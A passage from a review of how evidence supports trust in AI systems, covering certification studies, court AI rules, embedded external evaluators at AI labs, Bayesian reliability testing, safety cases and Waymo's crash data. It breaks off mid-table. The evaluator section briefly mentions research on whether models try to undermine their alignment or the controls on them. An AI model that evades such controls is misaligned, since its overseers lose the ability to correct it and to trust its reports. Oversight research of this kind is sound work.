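Habli and colleagues object to the inference from "we followed the process for this level" to "the software fails as rarely as this level requires". They call it a large inductive gap, because the premise can be true and the conclusion false.

They distinguish two quantities that a single "level" combines. Integrity is how rarely the software fails, and assurance is how much confidence the evidence justifies in that failure rate. After 10,000 realistic trials, a shop might be very sure that its agent gets one refund in 50 wrong, which is high assurance of low integrity. A new agent might make almost no mistakes while its owner has no grounds for believing so. Complying with a prescribed process gives confidence in the process. Somebody still has to explain why that confidence extends to the product, and why it is enough for the failure rate the product needs.

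They quote two earlier critics. Redmill wrote in 2000 that the processes in IEC 61508 reflect value judgements, and that even following them carefully does not necessarily achieve the intended level. McDermid went further in 2001. He thought the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software that fails less often, although he conceded that his assessment was not conclusive. Redmill's point would hold even if strict processes usually worked, but if McDermid was right, a higher level might be no reason to expect better software.

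The gap causes trouble when engineers combine parts into a system. Aircraft designers need a failure rate for the software alongside the rates for the pumps and sensors. Often the software team can tell them only that the software met the objectives for level A, which Habli and colleagues consider of little relevance to the safety of the whole aircraft.

They still see value in process, because a rigorous process gives people reason to believe the tests and proofs it produces. A sceptical buyer shown the shop's 2,995 clean refund trials would ask whether the testers were independent of the developers, how they chose the requests, whether they ran the version that went live and whether they threw away any bad runs. These are questions about process, and an audit trail could answer most of them. Proofs need the same support, because somebody has to check that the mathematical model matches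 the real software.

This reply is persuasive, but it makes process evidence depend on product evidence. Perfect records can't make up for tests that left out some of the customers' languages. Habli and colleagues therefore want the rigour of each activity to depend on how heavily its results are relied on, whereas a prescriptive standard applies the same list of activities to every product at a given level.

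### Whether certified practice predicts better results

Researchers can test McDermid's doubt by comparing the products of organisations with stricter and looser processes. The few such studies have mixed results, and none of those below concerns AI.

The most direct support comes from *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (2000), in which Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter studied 30 software products from one large company. They graded the company's process on the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale of how disciplined a software organisation is. Products developed under a more mature process had higher quality. Data from one company can't show that the pattern is general, though, and the company's staff and tools may also have improved over the same years.

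In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, with similar ones that did not. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure as ISO 9001, so this study is probably the closest comparison available. It did not measure the quality of what the companies sold, however, and well-run companies may be more inclined to seek a certificate.

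A certificate can even be a sign of untrustworthiness. Edelman (2011) found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that websites with a TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little to verify applicants, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. Such a seal fails Jacovi and Miller's causal test, since a worse site could get it as easily as a better one.

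These results suggest that the assessor's willingness to refuse certification matters more than whether a certificate exists. A buyer could learn something from the share of applicants that a certification body rejects or sends back to fix problems, but that figure seldom appears on the certificate. There seems to be no comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001, which is only three years old.

### Courts that wanted error rates

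In the New York court system, people looked for product evidence, could not find it and relied on process evidence instead. Williams, who works for the court system, analysed its AI rules and policies and the bar associations' reports and training materials. Since June 2026, judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone using AI for a filing to understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations", review the result carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases.

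Following that rule well requires knowing how often a tool fails at a particular task. Legal educators tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate, and advisers on court technology recommend independent testing. The state bar association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are not available, but still instructs lawyers to vet tools for reliability.

Williams describes what the institutions prescribe instead:

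| Substitute | Why it falls short |
|---|---|
| Written policies | "Verify the output" doesn't tell a lawyer how much checking this tool needs for this task |
| Training | Teachers can't pass on error rates that nobody has measured |
| Human review | A reviewer can spot an invented case but will struggle to notice a missing one |
| Specialists | They have no settled body of evidence to draw on |
| Private pilots and local tests | Each office uses its own documents and methods, so nobody can compare or combine the results |

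In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case from Mississippi, a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents with invented material. An assessor who checked only whether the firm had a policy would have passed the firm. Similarly, when the New York courts' technology division approves an AI tool, it vouches that the product is technologically safe to use, not that it is suitable for a particular legal task.

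Some legal work can be measured. For more than a decade, courts have accepted software that finds relevant documents for a lawsuit. Reviewers can label a sample of the documents and calculate recall, the share of relevant documents that the software found, and precision, the share of its selections that were relevant. This works because the collection is fixed and people can agree, at a reasonable cost, on the right answer for each document in the sample, whereas a brief has no comparable set of right answers to check it against.

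The diagnosis covers one state and rests on one author's reading, and saying there is "no evidence" would overstate it. Williams cites a study in which commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. This is useful evidence, but it covers a few products at one time and doesn't show how a tool will perform on another lawyer's task. Besides estimating reliability, court procedure also assigns responsibility, because a lawyer who signs a filing is answerable for its errors however often the tool makes them.

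### Who does the checking

Assessors need a method, and most of the available ones cover either how an organisation works or how its system performs. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, set out a procedure for outsiders that covers both. It came from Carnegie Mellon University and works as follows:

1. The assessor identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and members of affected communities.
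2. She interviews them about each stage of the system's life, from the decision to use AI at all to monitoring after release, and collects data, code, models and documents.
3. She grades every topic twice, once for the process and once for the outcome, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.
4. She gives the whole system one of four overall grades and recommends improvements.

One topic is whether a system fits the way an organisation works. A team that consulted widely and got approval for the changes would earn a high process grade, but if the old way of working was better in every relevant respect, the outcome grade would be "lagging". An assessor who looked only at process would have missed the failure. The lowest overall grade is for inadequate access, so a company that withholds its records gets a visible result and the assessor doesn't have to guess.

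Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. They interviewed four employees about a tool that tagged business documents at a large private firm, and seven people, including three users, about a tool that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions. They report early evidence that the procedure is usable and finds problems specific to each system.

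Kim and colleagues emphasise that this evidence is preliminary. Members of the research team ran both trials, and they used interviews from the first trial to help design the grading scheme they then applied to it. Nobody from the communities affected by either system took part. The firm had already withdrawn its tool and the agency was still testing its own, so neither trial could compare grades with the record of a system in use. Kim and colleagues do not claim that a better process causes better outcomes. They grade both because each is an incomplete signal, and write that a proper test of effectiveness would need a randomised study over several years.

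Even a good method depends on who applies it. *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, from the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, recommends an agreed set of skills, regular tests of competence, public registers of assurers, a complaints process and published disciplinary decisions. It also suggests that assurers carry professional insurance once insurers offer it. These measures would give assurers something to lose by approving bad systems, and buyers could check whether an assurer had a history of doing so.

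There is better evidence on whether it matters who pays the assessor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Emissions are much easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI model, so the repeat checks might be harder to copy for AI than the payment rules.

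Some of the CSIRO practitioners wanted AI components to carry credentials, so that a buyer could check who had vouched for a component before building it into a product. Such a credential would not cover the combined system. The buyer would still have to find out, for example, whether a certified language model could cause a certified payment tool to pay the wrong person.

### Assessors inside AI companies

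Developers of the most advanced models have begun to let outside assessors work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that companies use their models internally long before release, so a test of the finished model can come too late, and that many risks also depend on the procedures and controls around a model. Apollo Research does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but benchmark scores cannot show whether a company's monitoring covers every place where it runs a model.

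In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety decisions because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outsiders can examine the material and publish their conclusions. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.

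In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms, for a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests:

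| | METR at Anthropic, as announced | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | OpenAI's alignment tests of trained models |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information, at OpenAI's request |
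| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Openness about limits | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and may say if redactions affected its conclusions |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that, and Transluce itself says the pilot is not comparable to employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but agrees that their access is much more restricted than Altman promised. The ban on publishing about internal-only models is a serious restriction, since risks before release were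 a main reason for placing assessors inside the company.

Some of OpenAI's terms are better for independence. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see the evidence behind the public report.

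Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. He also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and thinks that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of them. The point about authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic can dismiss METR, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners. There is some evidence, however, that METR's judgment is independent. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but publicly disagreed with the company by finding it plausible that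 the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

A financial auditor also has accounting rules to check a company against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might undermine human control. Without them, someone assessing an AI company has to use judgement, whereas a DO-178B assessor can work through a list of objectives. Cotra concludes that companies should make the evidence public so that other researchers can test the assessor's judgement and help to develop standards.

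In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose that assessors at least state how deeply they looked. Their four AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited audit of specific systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels grade the audit, so a company could reach the highest level and still receive a damning report. Readers would need to remember this, because people easily mistake an integrity level for a measured failure rate.

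METR's first major report from inside Anthropic illustrates Cotra's concern. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had happened. The terms for an earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, allowed less freedom. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it redacted nothing.

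Readers of the October assessment therefore know that evidence is missing, but must rely on METR's account of what that evidence shows. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the omitted information could speed up other developers, but accepted that leaving it out makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that keeping the material from competitors did not justify keeping it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

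## Combining process and product evidence

A buyer often has both process and product evidence, such as a supplier's development records and the results of a few hundred trials, and has to decide what they support together. The records can help her judge whether the trials were sound, but a good process may also be a reason to expect few failures before anyone runs a trial. Conservative Bayesian inference quantifies that expectation and combines it with the trial results. An assurance case sets out the whole argument in writing so that others can look for its weak points.

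### A belief about the process, then trials

Bayesian inference starts from a prior belief and updates it with data. The usual calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify so many numbers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require the assessor to state only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, the engineers' target. The assessor bases θ on evidence from before the trials, such as design checks, simulations and the quality of the development process.

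Suppose the engineers behind the shop's refund agent aimed for at most one wrong refund in 100,000 (ε = 0.00001), and an assessor is 90% confident from their records that they succeeded (θ = 0.9). The shop wants to claim with 95% confidence (c = 0.95) that the agent gets at most one refund in 1,000 wrong (p = 0.001).

Many beliefs fit the assessor's statement, because it leaves open where the other 10% belongs. The method uses the belief that is least favourable to the shop's claim:

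- It puts the 90% on a failure rate of exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal.
- It puts the 10% just above p. An agent with that failure rate breaks the claim, and it is harder to catch than a worse agent, which would fail sooner.

Among 1,000 agents that match this belief, 900 would fail once in 100,000 refunds and 100 would fail just over once in 1,000. After 755 trials each, about 893 of the good agents and 47 of the bad ones would have no failures. The good ones would make up 95% of the 940 that passed, so 755 clean trials are enough for the shop's claim.

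In general, the confidence after n clean trials is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this equal to c and solving for n gives

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]

For the shop, the top of the fraction is ln(2.111) = 0.7472 and the bottom is 0.0009905, which gives 754.4, or 755 whole trials. A less confident assessor needs many more:

| Prior confidence that the agent meets its goal (θ) | Clean trials needed |
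|---|---|
| 0.9 | 755 |
| 0.5 | 2,973 |
| 0.1 | 5,191 |

The zero-failure bound, which ignores the process, requires 2,995 trials for the same target. An assessor whose prior confidence is below about 0.49 therefore needs more trials than someone who never looked at the process. This happens because Zhao and colleagues calculate the chance that an agent that passed is good, while the zero-failure bound doesn't. That chance is hard to raise to 95% if most agents are bad to begin with.

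The method was developed with self-driving cars in mind. In 2013 American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Suppose a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than that, and wants 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Its cars must drive 69 million miles without a fatality if θ is 0.9, and 476 million if θ is 0.1. A widely cited RAND Corporation study used the classical calculation and arrived at 275 million miles.

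A single failure can cancel the reduction in trials. Once a failure occurs, the assessor also has to state the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, since even perfect software can't prevent a tyre from bursting. Suppose this rate is 1 in 10 million for refunds. The least favourable belief now puts the 90% on that rate, because an agent that good would hardly ever fail, so the failure is strong evidence that the agent isn't that good. The shop would need about 10,000 trials with no second failure, compared with about 4,740 under the classical calculation.

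### Claims that testing cannot reach

No number of clean trials will let this assessor claim a failure rate below ε. She is 90% confident that the agent fails at most once in 100,000 refunds, which is compatible with it failing exactly that often. If the shop wants to claim a rate of 1 in a million, the least favourable belief assigns zero probability to failure rates that low, and no data can raise a probability of zero.

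Claims just above ε are possible but require many trials. With θ at 0.9, the shop would need about 747,000 clean trials to claim 1.1 failures in 100,000, compared with about 272,000 under the zero-failure bound. The restriction comes from the assessor's belief, not from the agent. If she had grounds for some confidence in a lower failure rate, she could add that to her prior, and testing could then support a stronger claim.

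Pessimistic assumptions also don't carry over from one question to another. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable belief for judging whether the failure rate is below p differs from the one for estimating the expected failure rate. An assessor who uses the first belief to estimate the expected failure rate will get a result that is too optimistic, while believing she has been careful.

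Poorly detailed records can also mislead a careful assessor. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider software that monitors a self-driving car and either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The software can fail by intervening for no reason or by missing a danger. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions and fails twice in each way, but a coarse log would show four failures without distinguishing the two kinds. They find that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively.

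The missing detail can be hard to recover. If the car brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it with a simulation that may be wrong. The shop can record the detail more easily if it starts early. Its log should separate refunds that the agent needlessly sent to a person from refunds that it wrongly paid, because a single count of errors would combine minor inconveniences with financial losses.

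### What an update does to old evidence

Suppose the agent passes its 755 trials and the supplier then updates the model. On the strict view that every changed program is a new one, the count goes back to zero. Zhao and colleagues allow some of the old evidence to survive. The assessor states how confident she is that the new version fails no more often than the old one, and the method again uses the least favourable belief that fits:

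| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra clean refunds | Extra fatality-free miles, after 69 million with the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 206 | About 19 million |
| 80% | 1,929 | About 170 million |

The last row requires more trials than the 755 the shop would need if it ignored the old version and assessed the new one from scratch. This is because the 755 figure assumes direct evidence, giving 90% confidence, that the new version meets the engineering goal. In the table, the assessor knows only how the new version probably compares with the old. If the shop's engineers have repeated all their design checks on the new version, they may do better to assess it from scratch.

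A very long clean record for the old version can even increase the number of trials the new version needs. The record makes it more plausible that the old version was exceptionally good, but it does not reduce the remaining doubt that the new version is much worse.

For a language model, even 80% may be too high. An update can raise a model's average score and still make it worse at reading refund policies, so a supplier's announcement of better benchmark results is not enough to justify a high figure. The shop can get better evidence by running both versions on the same refund requests.

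### Where the prior could come from

An assessor can enter any θ into the formula, and a team that wants to stop after 755 trials has a motive to choose 0.9. Zhao and colleagues would base θ on the fraction of similar systems that, after similar checks, turned out over long use to be free of dangerous faults. They would then reduce that fraction to allow for doubts about the data.

Few organisations have such a history for AI. Even if every earlier agent had met its goal, the shop would need 29 of them to show with 95% confidence that its process succeeds at least 90% of the time, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. It would also need about 300,000 refunds without a failure from each agent to establish that the agent failed less than once in 100,000. And the earlier agents would have to be similar to the new one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety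 Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a large model's capabilities after training rather than specifying them beforehand, so success with last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

A management-system certificate doesn't supply the number either, since nobody knows what share of certified companies' models fail less than once in 100,000 uses.

An assessor can defend a high θ more easily for the ordinary software around the model, such as the shop's payment tool, where engineers can prove that the spending limit holds. Zhao and colleagues expect something similar in cars, where a simple safety subsystem that stops the vehicle may not need machine learning. With such a proof, the shop could justify strong prior confidence that the agent will not make large unapproved payments, but not that it will send small refunds to the right customers, because that depends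 on the model.

The assessor must also avoid counting evidence twice. If a good test run contributed to her 90%, she can't count the same trials toward the 755. For claims that depend mainly on a language model, it is probably most honest to publish the required number of trials for several values of θ and let readers choose, or to use the zero-failure bound and leave θ out.

### Claims, arguments and confidence

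Much of what a buyer needs to know won't fit into θ. An assurance case can hold more of it, because it is a written argument with three parts, which Lee and colleagues define as follows:

- A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system.
- Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result.
- An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim.

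When the property in question is safety, engineers call the document a safety case.

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues recommend writing two arguments. The safety argument shows how the system controls each hazard, and every claim in it must be about the system or its parts. The confidence argument explains why a sceptical reader should believe the safety argument. For example, a test report may mislead because the testers wrote poor cases, used a faulty method to decide which answers were right, departed from the procedure or accidentally tested the wrong version. The confidence argument addresses each of these doubts and lists any that remain.

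They want the two kept apart because engineers writing a single argument tend to include anything that might bear on safety. The document grows until neither its writers nor its reviewers can see gaps in the argument.

Under this division, most process evidence belongs in the confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues expect that argument to consist mainly of claims about the process, such as how the team planned its tests and controlled its versions.

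### A case for the refund agent

The shop's top claim might be that its agent handles refunds for its own customers at an acceptable risk. The shop has to define "acceptable", for example as no more than 1 wrong refund in 1,000 and no payment above €100 without an approval. It also has to list the hazards that the case covers, including wrong amounts, wrong recipients and repeated claims for the same item. The case might then look like this:

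| Argument | Claim | Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The payment tool holds every refund above €100 until someone approves it | A machine-checked proof of the tool's rule | Product |
| Safety | The agent gets no more than 1 refund in 1,000 wrong | 2,995 clean trials of the agent with its tools and instructions | Product |
| Safety | Staff reject bad proposals | Results from bad proposals that the shop planted among real ones | Product |
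| Confidence | The trial requests resemble real ones | Record of how the testers drew the sample, by month and language | Process |
| Confidence | The checker recognises every listed kind of wrong refund | Review of the checker by someone who didn't write it | Process |
| Confidence | The testers reported every run | Append-only log of all runs, with its latest hash held outside the shop | Process |
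| Confidence | The shop tested the version that is now live | Matching version entries in the audit trail | Process |

A reviewer's job is to look for defeaters, which are conditions that would weaken or invalidate a claim. People often write them as sentences beginning with "unless". *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone that can fly safely in the current wind, unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up.

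For the refund agent, one defeater is "unless the supplier has changed the model since the trials". If the shop requests the model by a general product name, the supplier may replace the model behind that name while the shop's own version entries still match. The 2,995 trials would then have tested a different agent from the one in use. The second claim would lose its main support, and so would the top claim. The first claim would still hold because the payment tool is the shop's own code.

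Lee and colleagues see this as a general weakness of safety cases for AI, since a system's owners often can't freeze a model that another company maintains. The shop could repair its case with a contract for a fixed version and a signed fingerprint of the model, or by repeating the trials after every update. Gohar and colleagues would also have the shop keep a card for each defeater, recording who raised it, which part of the system it affects, how the shop responded and what risk remains. They have tried the cards on two example systems but have not yet studied how well people use them.

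### Whether safety cases work

British regulators of nuclear power, railways and defence have required safety cases for years, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, found almost no research on whether writing them makes anything safer. The main study relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work, and reports from successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. This criticism comes from researchers close to the method. All three work at York, where much of it originated, and Hawkins had helped to devise the separate confidence argument.

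They take the objection about confirmation bias especially seriously. A team that sets out to argue that its system is safe may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Safety cases also cost money that a company could spend on other safety work, and some engineers think detailed, prescriptive standards would be a better use of it. Habli and colleagues warn that without better evidence, the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy".

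They don't conclude that safety cases fail. Few companies publish their cases, and nobody is likely to pay to develop the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without. They also suggest that the method could work even if nobody reads the final document, because writing the argument may force engineers to understand their system better. If that is the main benefit, automation could remove it. Lee and colleagues propose software that imports test results and updates the case automatically, which would keep the case current but might give engineers less reason to think the argument through.

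Habli still sees promise in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) revisits their foundations for the most advanced AI models.

OpenAI has begun to work towards safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

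In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company limits risk between training and release by aligning the model, confining it to isolated environments, blocking dangerous uses and monitoring its behaviour. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short.

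A review of this kind need not rest on a full safety case, but the rule attaches consequences to the evidence, which a model card does not. However, OpenAI gathers the evidence itself, decides how much is enough, and loses money if the evidence falls short. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Whether this oversight is enough to counter confirmation bias depends on how hard the reviewers look for defeaters. Outsiders can judge that only if they see the objections as well as the conclusion.

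### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published an unusual amount of both kinds of evidence. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

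| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

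Waymo did the analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but other people can check much of it. The company has to report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and it publishes the data behind the comparison. Its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Waymo's cars often travel empty between passengers, which could lower the injury rate. But the injury figures include people outside the car, and airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, fell by as much as injuries did.

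Critics can still object to the comparison on several grounds, most of which Waymo acknowledges. The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars, and sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to beat. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed the objection about old cars by comparing Waymo with human drivers in recent models. Over 25 million miles, it found 90% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo. The any-injury benchmark also includes an upward adjustment for crashes that people don't report to the police, based on a national estimate that may not fit every city.

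The benefit also varies by city. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven relatively little, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The results are therefore strong evidence about safety on city streets in mild climates, but only weak evidence about how the cars would perform on a freeway in a Minnesota winter.

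Waymo does not compare fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles. At the 2013 rate for human drivers, its 271.3 million miles would include about three fatal events, too few for a reliable comparison. RAND's figure of 275 million miles, though close to Waymo's total, assumes no fatalities and a vehicle that never changes.

Waymo's crash record pools every software and hardware release, so it shows how well the programme has done on average, but not whether the latest release is as good. For evidence about the latest release, Waymo relies on the tests and safety case it prepares before each release. The crash record supports this process, because it shows that releases which passed it went on to have few serious crashes. An assessor could derive a well-founded θ from this kind of history, and separate results for each release would make the evidence stronger.

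### Waymo's audits and a hazard that crash rates miss

In 2025 the German testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme for producing safety cases and its remote-assistance programme. In remote assistance, a person answers questions from a car that encounters a confusing situation, while the car keeps control of the driving. Waymo reports that the auditors read the safety-case policies, interviewed staff to see whether they followed them, and spent several days watching the remote-assistance operation. The auditors found that the safety-case programme met an industry guideline and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases, and that remote assistance met another industry guideline.

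This is process evidence about a fairly remote process. The auditors checked how Waymo makes and manages its safety cases. Their finding does not mean they examined all the evidence in a particular case and agreed that the car was safe enough. Waymo's announcement includes no criticisms or recommendations from the auditors and does not identify who paid them, though the Gujarat experiment suggests that payment can matter a good deal. The audit supports the confidence argument for Waymo's cars because a company with a disciplined procedure is less likely to overlook a hazard or test the wrong version.

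In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past stopped school buses, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation into such incidents in Austin. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened another investigation the same month, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. A car that illegally passes a school bus and hits nobody does not appear in crash statistics, however dangerous the manoeuvre was. To find that fault before a child was hurt, someone had to list passing stopped school buses as a hazard and count how often the cars did it.

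## How people respond to evidence

Most people deciding whether to ride in a Waymo will judge the service by how smoothly the car drives and what their friends say about it, although they could study its crash record, the audit announcement and the school-bus recall. Good evidence justifies people's trust only if they, or someone they rely on, see it and understand it correctly.

### From cue to judgement

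Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, describe this process in their trustworthiness assessment model, which they adapted from research on how people judge each other's personalities. People can't observe extraversion directly, so they infer it from cues such as colourful clothes and talkativeness. Similarly, users infer how well a system works from cues such as a test score, a certification seal or a recent mistake. Schlicker and colleagues call the resulting estimate "perceived trustworthiness", which is close to what Bauer calls trust.

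The estimate's accuracy depends on four conditions, two concerning the system and two concerning the person:

| Condition | Depends on | How it could fail for a Waymo passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the cue carries information about trustworthiness | System | Smooth steering says little about how the car treats school buses |
| Availability: the person could get the cue | System | Waymo's published crash rates don't separate the latest release from older ones |
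| Detection: the person notices the cue | Person | The passenger never looks up the crash rates |
| Utilisation: the person interprets the cue correctly | Person | The passenger assumes the rates also apply to freeways in snow |

*Trust in AI* (2024) lists the same conditions and describes relevant cues as those about a system's performance. A cue about data handling is also relevant to a user who worries about privacy.

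The model helps identify which remedy might work. For example, publishing another report makes more evidence available but doesn't help people who overlook or misread the existing evidence. But the model is conceptual and doesn't predict how often each condition fails.

In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues report that people differed in their judgments of medical agents built on language models because they had different benchmarks, standards and theories of how such systems work. For example, a patient who compares an agent with her doctor may judge it more harshly than one who compares it with a web search. The same evidence can therefore affect two people differently.

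### What counts as success

Higher trust is a poor measure of whether evidence works, because a misleading seal can raise trust too. A better measure is whether people accept more of a system's correct outputs and reject more of its wrong ones. Suppose an employee at the online shop reviews 100 proposed refunds, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The results might be:

| What the reviewer sees | Right refunds approved | Wrong refunds rejected | Correct decisions |
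|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal alone | 81 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 86 |
| The proposal and a reassuring seal | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 |
| The proposal, the photograph and the refund policy | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90 |

The reviewer makes the same number of correct decisions with the seal as with the photograph, but stops catching errors with the seal. Researchers therefore need to report both rates. Which result is better for the shop depends on whether paying a wrong refund costs more than refusing a good one.

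This measure requires researchers to know which outputs are right. Most of the experiments below measured trust, intentions or editing instead, so they can show that evidence influenced people but not that it improved their decisions.

### Certificates and proofs for investors

Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an online bank's adviser to invest. They randomly assigned each person to one of four advisers: an AI with no quality assurance, a certified AI, a formally verified AI or a certified human.

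The study comes close to comparing process and product evidence directly. The certified group read that TÜV had confirmed that the AI met standards and followed appropriate processes, but that this did not ensure that the AI worked correctly. The verified group read that a formal proof guaranteed correct results but did not ensure appropriate processes.

| Average response | AI, no assurance | Certified AI | Verified AI | Certified human |
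|---|---|---|---|---|
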